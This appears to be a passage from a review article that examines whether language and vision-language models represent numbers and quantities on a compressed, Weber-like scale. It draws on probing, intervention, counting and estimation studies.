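The figures for Llama's layer 23 are inconsistent. Cacioli's table gives the average change as 0.001, but the discussion gives 0.011, compared with 0.009 for random directions. Both fit the ratio of 1.22, since 0.0011/0.0009 equals 0.011/0.009. If the smaller figure is right, layer 23 hardly responds to any shift. If the larger one is right, a shift along the magnitude direction still has more than a third of its early effect, and the ratio is low mainly because random shifts have more effect in layer 23 than in layer 5.

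The direction itself is also uncertain. The probe had far more weights than numbers to fit, so many other directions would have predicted the numbers just as well. Cacioli confirmed that the main direction of variation in the hidden states followed the logarithm of the number, with a correlation above 0.80, but did not try other directions that fit equally well. A model could also use magnitude in a way that a shift in one direction does not affect. The weak effects in late layers therefore do not prove that those layers ignore magnitude.

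### A magnitude direction that controls Qwen's answers

A more precise experiment in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. It studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completes the sentence "The maximum of 61 and 12 is". The model gave the right answer for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers, so its answers show no distance effect.

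The researchers used distributed alignment search, which searches for directions in hidden states by exchanging values between two prompts. They ran the model on 99 and 61 and recorded where the hidden state for 99 lay along a candidate direction. They then ran it on 12 and 61 and moved the hidden state for 12 to the recorded position along that direction. The search adjusts the direction until such exchanges reverse the model's choice as often as possible.

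With the best direction, in layer 13, the model answered that the maximum of 12 and 61 is 12. The exchange changed which of the two numbers the model chose, but the number itself still came from the prompt, so the answer was 12 and not 99. This worked in 94% of 400 new examples. Qwen's hidden states for numbers form a curved shape in several dimensions, but a single direction was enough to control the comparison.

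Hindupur and colleagues also traced what happens next. In layer 14 an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, copies the magnitude of the first number to the position of the second. The hidden state there then contains both magnitudes in nearly perpendicular directions:

x = v₁ · f₁(y₁) + v₂ · f₂(y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are the directions, and f₁ and f₂ convert each number into a position. Twelve neurons in layers 14 and 15 do much of the comparing. Some respond only to numbers in a limited range, and others combine these partial results into a verdict for the whole range.

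This sequence suggests why Cacioli found only weak effects in late layers. Qwen completes the comparison by layer 15 of 28. If Llama compares numbers at a similar depth, shifting a number's own hidden state in layer 23 comes too late to affect the comparison, however orderly the geometry is there.

The evidence for the first number's direction is odd because replacing the entire hidden state at the same place, which should carry at least as much information, reversed the choice only 7% of the time. Changing a direction found by such a search can sometimes affect the choice through a pathway that the model does not normally use, a risk Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. The result for the second number is more secure. Its direction is the main direction of variation, which the researchers found without using the model's answers, and exchanging it reversed the choice 79% of the time.

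The experiment is good evidence that a model can compare numbers by their magnitudes, but much weaker evidence that compression matters. The researchers fitted logarithmic curves to the positions along each direction but did not test whether straight lines would fit worse. A model can compare two numbers perfectly on any line that keeps them in order. The numbers in the patching tests were also at least ten apart and had different first digits. Qwen also compares 61 and 62 correctly, but it might use its digit codes for such close pairs. The researchers showed that these directions are enough to change an answer, but not that the model needs them.

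### What hidden states contain and what models answer

Yuchi and colleagues tried to read the answers to their mixed-notation comparisons, such as 5.7 × 10² versus 580, from the hidden states. They first estimated each number separately with their log-magnitude probes and picked the larger estimate. This worked well for numbers that were far apart, but became less reliable when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two and was no better than guessing when they differed by less than about 15%.

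A second kind of probe, trained on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, directly predicted which number was larger. It too did worse on close numbers, but it was more accurate overall than comparing the magnitude probes' estimates of the two numbers, and much more accurate in four of the seven open models. Those models seem to compare numbers more precisely than the magnitude estimates would allow, so they apparently do not rely only on these estimates, which have a Weber-like error pattern. Some of the imprecision may also come from the probes rather than the models.

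The models' own answers were far less accurate, but further training closed most of the gap. The table gives the accuracy of the second probe, of the models' answers, and of their answers after two kinds of further training:

| Model | Probe | Answers | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with a probe term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
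| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Average of seven models | 96.4% | 57.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

Some of the failures came from answering by position, regardless of the numbers' values. The prompt contained one solved example, and when Yuchi and colleagues swapped its two numbers, Llama-2-7B switched from always choosing the second number to always choosing the first. Adding more examples, up to five, helped every model. But when the numbers were within about 7% of each other, the smaller models still answered at chance, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini got 75% to 85% right. Closeness therefore made the task harder even for models that were not answering by position.

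The models' answers also generally became less accurate as the numbers got longer, while the probes' accuracy did not fall. Under Weber's law, accuracy should depend only on the ratio between the numbers, so difficulty in reading or writing long numerals is a more natural explanation for the decline.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 8,000 comparisons removed about four fifths of the errors. For the last column, the researchers trained each model to give the right answer and at the same time to make the comparison easier for a probe to read from a layer near the end. The quantity to minimise was

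L = L_answer + 0.02 · L_probe,

where L_answer penalises wrong text and L_probe penalises a probe that picks the wrong number. This removed more than a third of the remaining errors on average, although Llama-3.1 did slightly worse.

Yuchi and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that better internal representations lead to better answers. But the probe term also trains the model on which number is larger, so it may help by providing a second training signal. The researchers also tried a term that rewarded accurate estimates of each number's logarithm. It did not improve the comparisons, and they suggest that the estimates were already accurate enough.

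Before any fine-tuning, the models whose first three layers gave the most accurate probes also answered best, even though probes did much better in later layers. This fits Cacioli's finding that shifts in early layers matter more. The link between early-layer probe accuracy and correct answers is only a correlation across seven models, and the researchers did not change any hidden states while the models were answering.

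### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Quantities with units give researchers a way to separate the size of a numeral from the size of what it describes. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, seven Qwen3 and Olmo3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters compared lengths and masses. For the quantities r₁u₁ and r₂u₂, where r is a number and u a unit of size s, the researchers defined the margin as

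margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂,

using logarithms to base 10. The margin is positive if the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m it is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

Accuracy was high when the margin was large and fell sharply as it approached zero. This happened in every model, with short and long unit names, and whether the prompt asked for the larger or smaller quantity. Comparisons between metric and imperial units were generally harder. On its own, the drop in accuracy at small margins would look like good evidence that the models place both quantities on a noisy logarithmic scale.

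The rival formulas that the researchers fitted to Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences, which they call surrogate models, count against that explanation. For near-ties between metric lengths, two coarse cues predicted the preferences far better than the true margin did. The same was true for most other units, as the shares of variance explained (R²) among near-ties show:

| Units compared | True margin | Which number and which unit is larger | Broad set of cues |
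|---|---|---|---|
| Metric lengths | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Imperial lengths | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Metric masses | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Metric and imperial masses | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Metric and imperial lengths | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.64 |

The low values for the true margin are expected, since the margin hardly varies among near-ties. A person comparing noisy magnitudes would also be hard to predict there, but their mistakes would be random. Qwen's preferences closely follow the number and unit cues in four of the five settings. In the fifth, which mixes metric and imperial lengths, the two simplest cues have a negative R², meaning they predict worse than the average would. The broad set still predicts Qwen's preferences in that setting, so they are systematic there too but follow a more complicated rule.

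Converting both quantities to a common scale did not help predict the preferences. For metric lengths, the surrogate with the two converted quantities had an R² of only 0.04 among near-ties. Using the exact logarithmic differences between the numbers and between the units as separate inputs raised this only to 0.06. Coarse information, such as whether the first number was larger or more than ten times larger, did predict the preferences.

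### How coarse cues can imitate a distance effect

Suppose, for example, that a model picks the length in metres as longer unless the number of centimetres is more than 1,000 times the number of metres. The correct cutoff is 100, so the model wrongly picks 1.2 m over 130 cm, where the number of centimetres is about 108 times the number of metres.

When the length in metres is larger, the rule is always right. When the length in centimetres is larger, the rule is wrong if the true ratio is below 10 and right if it is above 10. If the two cases are equally common, accuracy is 50% for ratios below 10 and 100% for ratios above 10. Accuracy therefore depends on the ratio between the lengths, even though the rule never calculates it. With other pairs of units, the step in accuracy would fall at different ratios, and averaging over many pairs would produce a gradual curve.

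Conflicting cues could also contribute to Cacioli's chance results for durations. The durations in each pair presumably differed by a factor of at most 3, as in the main task, while an hour is 60 minutes and a day is 24 hours. So when the two durations have different units, the one with the larger unit almost always has the smaller number. A model that compared only the units, or only the numbers, would be right about half the time.

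To test whether the cues affect the answers, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* also used distributed alignment search to look for one group of directions for the difference between the numbers and another for the difference between the units. It then replaced the values in each group with values from a different prompt. Suppose the number difference comes from a prompt in which the second number is 150 times the first, and the unit difference from one that compares kilometres with metres. The model should then choose the first quantity, because a factor of 1,000 is larger than a factor of 150.

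Across four layers of Qwen3-4B-Base and three training runs, the model gave the predicted answer 88% to 96% of the time, where chance is 50%. The effect was strongest at the end of the second quantity, once the model had processed both. Directions for the two quantities on a common scale also performed above chance, but consistently worse.

This supports the idea that the models treat numbers and units separately, but it does not confirm that they use only coarse cues, because the predicted answers depend on the exact size of both differences. The directions also took up 1,024 dimensions in total, which gave the search a lot of freedom. The researchers say that neither the surrogates nor the interventions uniquely identify the mechanism.

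The hidden states contain compressed information about the comparison. In layer 18 of Qwen3-4B-Base, a regression recovered the logarithmic margin much more accurately than the ordinary difference in length. As in the mixed-notation task, this information did not determine the answer in close cases.

These results apply to models that answer immediately. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning first, often converted the units. For example, it turned 4.597 cm into 45.97 mm and correctly judged 46.431 mm to be larger. Once both quantities are in the same unit, only the two numerals remain to be compared, and a model could do that with a magnitude direction like the one in Qwen2.5. A model could also use such a direction to produce the cue for which number is larger, so a model that relies on heuristics for quantities with units may still use a number line for the numerals themselves.

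## Whether the effects appear when quantities are counted or estimated

The spelling and frequency of "47" can affect how a model handles that numeral, but they should matter much less when the model counts 47 dots or tracks the length of a 47-character line. If Weber-like effects came only from such properties of numerals, they should disappear in these tasks.

An observer who follows Weber's law gives estimates centred on the true number, with a spread proportional to it. If the standard deviation is 15% of the number, which is typical of adults, the chance of naming the exact number is about 50% for 5 items, 26% for 10 and 13% for 20. Whatever percentage of the number the standard deviation is, sets have to become about five times as large for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%.

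Other kinds of inaccuracy produce different error patterns. A process that counts items one by one and occasionally misses one also gets less accurate as sets grow. But if the misses are independent, the spread of its answers grows with the square root of the number of items, so quadrupling the items only doubles the spread. A model that answers "4" or "6" to most pictures makes many errors without estimating quantity at all.

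### Keeping track of the length of a line

Some texts, such as old emails and source code, break every line at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model must track how many characters the current line contains, although tokens are not labelled with their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The count appears in neither the input nor the output, so this is an unusually clean test of how a model represents magnitude without numerals.

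The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that the model predicted the line breaks well by the third line. They then used an automatic method to extract features, which are recurring patterns of activation, from the hidden states. Ten features tracked the character count. One was active from roughly 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65, and for most counts, two features were active at once. Features for higher counts responded over wider ranges.

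This widening resembles the tuning of number neurons in macaques. If the neurons' response curves all have the same width on a logarithmic axis, their widths on a linear axis are proportional to the neurons' preferred numbers. A neuron tuned to 20 then responds over a range four times as wide as one tuned to 5.

Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, even though a linear probe had predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the averages. The researchers argue that a curve can separate neighbouring counts without any very large vectors, whereas a straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 positions distinguishable.

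Two causal tests show that the model uses this curve. Removing its dimensions from an early layer greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The second test used a prompt with a 50-character limit and 42 characters already on the last line, where the next word, "aluminum", does not fit. The researchers replaced the average hidden state for 42 with the average for another count c:

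new state = old state − average(42) + average(c).

Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The model also compares two magnitudes in this task: the current character count and the width of earlier lines, which it stores at their line breaks. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with slightly larger widths, so each head responds strongly when the end of the line is near. Several heads do this with different offsets, and their combined output represents the number of characters remaining at roughly even intervals. So the comparison does not obviously produce a compressed scale, even though the features for the counts themselves widen.

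### Other reasons for the widening

Weber's law requires the ranges to widen in proportion to the count, so widening alone does not establish it. Gurnee and colleagues describe the widening as slow and do not fit a rate to it. They also described the curve with waves of fixed period, which do not account for the widening. This description captured at most 10% less of the variation than the best one with the same number of components, so the departure from an evenly spaced code seems fairly small.

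Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line acts as an anchor. Counts near zero have a fixed boundary on one side, and the features may form outwards from there. Feature dictionaries of three different sizes produced similar response curves, so the widening is probably not an artifact of one dictionary.

The way the model computes the count could also cause widening. Attention heads in the first layer estimate the count by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by an average token length of about four characters, then correct for longer or shorter tokens. If the corrections are imperfect, errors build up along the line. Independent errors would make the spread at 120 characters twice the spread at 30, whereas Weber's law would make it four times.

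Frequency is another possible explanation. Every full line has a tenth character, but only long lines have a hundredth, so efficient coding would also give short counts finer resolution. The digit-string explanation is the weakest here, because the hundredth character of a line has no extra digit to distinguish it from the ninety-ninth.

### Counting items in a text

When models count items in a text and write down the total, their accuracy does not follow Weber's law. *The Position Curse* (2026) asked Qwen3.5 models how many items were in lists of up to 20. The 2-billion-parameter model was right 78% of the time, the 4-billion model 96% and the 9-billion model 100%. An observer who followed Weber's law, with estimates that had a spread of 15% of the true number, would give the correct total for a 20-item list about one time in eight.

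Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, had 205 models count identical items, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. Each model whose counting limit they could determine was almost always right up to that limit and almost always wrong beyond it. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% as the sequence grew by a tenth of the model's limit. Under Weber's law, the same drop would require a fivefold increase in length.

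The errors also differed from those expected of Weber-like estimation. Many answers were off by a constant amount, often exactly 100, and others were certain round numbers regardless of the true total. One leading model counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs did, a difference that would not be expected from a sense of quantity independent of notation.

Models may still keep an approximate count internally. Dai and Fan trained probes to read the running count from the hidden states of six open models. Beyond a model's limit, the count read from an early layer still rose with the true count, at 30% to 50% of its previous rate in five of the six models. The count read from the last layer fell. The early layer therefore still carried some information about magnitude when the answer was wrong, but the noise in this weaker signal need not be proportional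 to the count.

*Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zorzi and Testolin, 2025) found that some models use a counting procedure when told to, but that none does so spontaneously. A test of estimation therefore has to establish whether the model is counting or estimating.

### Naming and drawing up to ten objects

Pictures remove numerals from the input. People can say how many objects they see almost without error for up to about four objects, which psychologists call subitizing, and they estimate larger sets roughly if they have no time to count. Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024), in *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, tested seven models with sets of 1 to 10 objects. Four models had to state the number of objects in a picture, and three image generators had to draw a requested number of objects.

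To test for scalar variability, the researchers compared the spread of a model's responses, SE(n), with their average, μ(n):

log SE(n) = α + β · log μ(n).

If the slope β is 1, doubling the average response doubles the spread, as Weber's law requires. A slope of 0.5 would mean square-root growth, and a slope of 0 a constant spread. In this table, an asterisk marks a slope significantly different from 1 and a dash marks a poor fit:

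| Model | Accuracy | Apples | People | Butterflies | Dots | Picture cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT (naming) | 28.0% | – | 1.11 | 1.14 | – | 1.37* |
| BLIP-2 (naming) | 29.6% | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-4V (naming) | 73.9% | – | 0.98 | 1.07 | 0.73* | 1.23 |
| Gemini (naming) | 70.6% | – | 0.62* | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (drawing) | 33.3% | 1.07 | 0.70* | 1.15 | 0.60* | not tested |
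| DALL-E 2 (drawing) | 38.7% | 1.53* | – | 1.49* | 0.82 | not tested |
| DALL-E 3 (drawing) | 47.7% | 0.98 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.98 | not tested |

DALL-E 3 fits Weber's law best, with slopes near 1 in all four categories. For most of the other models, the result depends on the type of object, which an abstract sense of number would not explain.

Passing this test is also weaker evidence than it appears. Each regression had at most ten points, so a slope as high as 1.23 did not differ significantly from 1. The formula also uses the average response instead of the true number, so it does not check whether the two are close. ViLT passed for people and butterflies even though it often miscounted one or two objects and tended to give stock answers such as 4 and 6.

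Cacioli found no scalar variability in hidden states for numerals. This does not contradict the slopes for DALL-E 3, because the finding is about how hidden states spread across sentences, not about errors in counting.

These models are now several generations old. *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI* (Testolin, Hou and Zorzi, 2025), the final version of the study, tests newer ones, and the best of them, Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, named 89% of the sets correctly. The paper also replaces the slopes with a comparison to an ideal observer who makes no errors up to four and has a Weber fraction of 0.15 above that. The responses of GPT-4V, Gemini and the two Qwen models correlated with the ideal observer's at 0.89 to 0.93.

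Even a model that never made a mistake would correlate with this observer at about 0.82, because both put most of their answers on or near the true number. This baseline assumes the observer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15%. Only correlation above the baseline can count as evidence for human-like estimation, and errors of one or two in either direction would produce much of that excess even if their spread did not grow in proportion to the true number.

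### Sets of up to 100

Weber's law is easier to detect over a larger range of numbers. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Numerosity VLM*, built a set of 10,800 artificial pictures of apples, butterflies and human figures. Each picture showed 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 or 100 objects, with the larger values spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

Six versions of the pictures separated number from other visual cues. In the basic version, every object had the same size, so more objects covered more area. A second version held the objects' total area constant, and a third kept the objects within a fixed outline. The other three removed texture, then shape, then colour, ending with grey dots.

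The researchers tested seven open models released between 2021 and 2025 and asked each to pick the number of objects from the 12 options. Three models scored only 16% to 27% and kept repeating a few answers whatever the picture showed. The other four scored 71% to 84%. The table gives the average accuracy and relative error (the error divided by the true number) of these four. The last column is a calculation for an observer whose estimates have a 15% spread and who picks the nearest option:

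| Objects | Models' accuracy | Models' relative error | Accuracy of a 15% observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 94.9% | 0.02 | – |
| 5 to 18 | 85.6% | 0.04 | 80% |
| 29 to 100 | 52.2% | 0.17 | 83% |

Weber's law predicts nearly constant accuracy here because the options spread out as the numbers grow, but the models' accuracy fell by 33 percentage points and their relative error quadrupled. They did slightly better than the observer on medium sets and much worse on large ones. This suggests that their process breaks down rather than having steady proportional noise.

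All the models also tended to underestimate sets of more than 50. The answer options probably exaggerate this tendency. The highest option was 100, so any wrong choice for 100 objects had to be too low.

Total area was not the main cue. Accuracy rose slightly when total area was held constant, from 77.8% to 79.1% in the better models, but the smaller sets then contained larger objects, which may have been easier to see. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) found that several more recent models named the number of objects in photographs more accurately for sets of 8 to 10 than for sets of 6 or 7. Weber's law cannot explain this dip, but recognition of familiar arrangements could.

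### Where the number gets lost

Fu, Li and colleagues used probes to find out where the weaker models went wrong. A vision-language model first passes the picture through a vision encoder, then converts the result into vectors that its language model can process. In good and bad counters alike, the probes could detect the number of objects both in early layers of the vision encoder and at its end. The worse counters, unlike the better ones, lost this information in the later layers of the language model. This evidence is only correlational.

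*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports a causal test on a smaller range. In models with up to 8 billion parameters shown 1 to 9 objects, one probe could read the true number and another the number the model was about to give, using different directions in the hidden states. In the one model where the researchers tried it, strengthening the directions the probes had identified improved counting.

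So a wrong answer does not imply that the model's internal estimate was equally wrong. The errors in written answers combine the spread of the visual representation with any errors introduced in converting it to a numeral, so the representation could follow Weber's law even if the written answers do not.

Fu, Li and colleagues also examined how the language models arrange the numerals 1 to 100. In the four models that counted better, a logarithmic curve fitted the main direction of variation with an average R² of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for a straight line. But a compressed line for numerals did not guarantee good counting, since InternVL3-1B had a logarithmic R² of 0.84 and the lowest counting accuracy of all seven models.

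### Estimating lengths, positions and durations

Counting has an exact answer that a capable model can find, but estimating a length by eye does not invite counting in the same way. In human experiments, such estimates show regression to the mean: people overestimate small magnitudes and underestimate large ones. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested models for this with a benchmark called BayesBench. It has four tasks:

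- the position of a marker on a line, from 0 to 1
- the ratio of a shorter line to a longer one
- the straight-line distance between the two ends of a winding path
- the duration of a conversation, judged from its transcript

The first three tasks came as text, as an image or as both. The text version used keyboard characters to draw lines. The nine models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o, Llama-4 Maverick, Qwen2.5 VL 32B, Mistral 24B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Phi 4 Multimodal and Gemma 3 4B. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could and gave each model its recent trials and answers as context. Three sessions covered overlapping ranges of short, medium and long magnitudes.

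Ma and colleagues fitted three kinds of observer to the answers. The linear observer's estimate is a straight-line function of the true value x, plus noise. The static Bayesian observer averages x with a fixed prior expectation m, weighting each by its precision τ (the inverse of its variance):

estimate = (τₓ · x + τₚ · m) / (τₓ + τₚ).

Suppose the true ratio of two lines is 0.9, the observer expects 0.5, and the measurement is three times as precise as the expectation. The estimate is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. For a true ratio of 0.1, it is 0.2. Both estimates regress to the mean, moving a quarter of the way towards 0.5. If blur made the measurement only as precise as the expectation, the estimates would move halfway, to 0.7 and 0.3.

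The sequential observer revises its expectation after every trial with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity:

new estimate = old estimate + K · (x − old estimate).

The gain K is larger when the old estimate is uncertain and smaller when the measurement is noisy. When K is 0.25, an old estimate of 0.5 and a new measurement of 0.9 give an updated estimate of 0.6. This observer's answers therefore depend on the order of the trials.

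Each observer also had a logarithmic version. If a duration is 100 seconds and the observer expects 25, weighting the two by the same 0.75 and 0.25 gives an estimate of 81 seconds on an ordinary scale and 71 on a logarithmic one. If the noise is constant on the logarithmic scale, these versions also follow Weber's law.

The researchers compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion, converted the scores into relative likelihoods, and combined these to measure the evidence for each property separately. For example, to test the Bayesian property, they compared the best Bayesian observer with the best non-Bayesian one, once with logarithms and once without, and averaged the results.

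BayesBench defines a Weber factor in the same way, by comparing the logarithmic versions with the others, but reports evidence only for the Bayesian and sequential factors. It therefore does not show whether the models' estimates follow Weber's law. Evidence of regression to the mean does not show this either, because it concerns where the estimates are centred and Weber's law concerns how widely they spread.

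Evidence for Bayesian behaviour was stronger with images than with text and, with one exception, generally stronger in the more accurate models. But a good static fit is weak evidence of Bayesian behaviour, because the static Bayesian observer is itself linear. The observer in the first example has a slope of 0.75 and an intercept of 0.125, and a linear observer with no expectations could have the same values. A model that always answers correctly shows no regression, whatever method it uses.

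Ma and colleagues therefore rely on how the answers change when conditions change. They told the models that the data were noisy, gave them the range of recent values, blurred the images by a constant or growing amount, and lengthened the history of trials. A Bayesian observer should give its expectations more weight in all five cases. For each change in each of the three tasks with images, a model scored +1 if the fitted weight rose or stayed the same, −1 if the weight fell, and 0 if the model almost ignored the stimulus.

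All nine models had positive totals, from 0.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 11.9 for GPT-5 Mini, out of a possible 15. This is better evidence than a static fit, but the scoring is lenient. Models earn points for a weight that does not change, and one prompt explicitly told them to behave like a Bayesian observer.

GPT-5 Mini also failed a related test on the path task, where the image affected its answers more than it should have when the model received both text and an image. Its error was about 0.01 with text alone and 0.2 with images alone, as a fraction of the error from always giving the middle value. If the errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average of the two estimates gives the image a weight of about 0.25%, because the weights depend on squared errors.

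### Numerals in the answer

Even when a question contains no numerals, a model that counts dots or judges a line usually has to write its answer as one, so the frequency and form of numerals can still affect the answer. For example, a preference for round answers could come from how often those numerals occur in text. Testolin and colleagues found that the numbers of objects in image captions follow a power law, with extra mentions of multiples of ten.

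*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested how accurately GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 count characters or words in a list. Accuracy depended strongly on how probable the correct answer was as a piece of text. When the models counted words, the size of the answer had no significant additional effect. Accuracy can therefore decline with larger numbers partly because their numerals are rarer in text.

To check whether the format of the answer causes the errors, Dai and Fan asked for totals as ordinary numerals, as English words and as separate digits. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only model in this test that tended to lose whole hundreds. Its answer was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors with numerals, 31 of 62 with words and 42 of 58 with separate digits. The format of the final answer was therefore not the main cause, although the model reasons in text before it answers and could have lost the hundred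 in that reasoning.

A stricter test would use a task that involves no numerals at any stage. Line breaking is such a task, and researchers could measure how far from the correct position a model breaks its lines. Under Weber's law, the spread of these errors should be three times as large for 120-character lines as for 40-character lines. If the model instead accumulates small independent errors from token to token, the spread should be only about 1.7 times as large.
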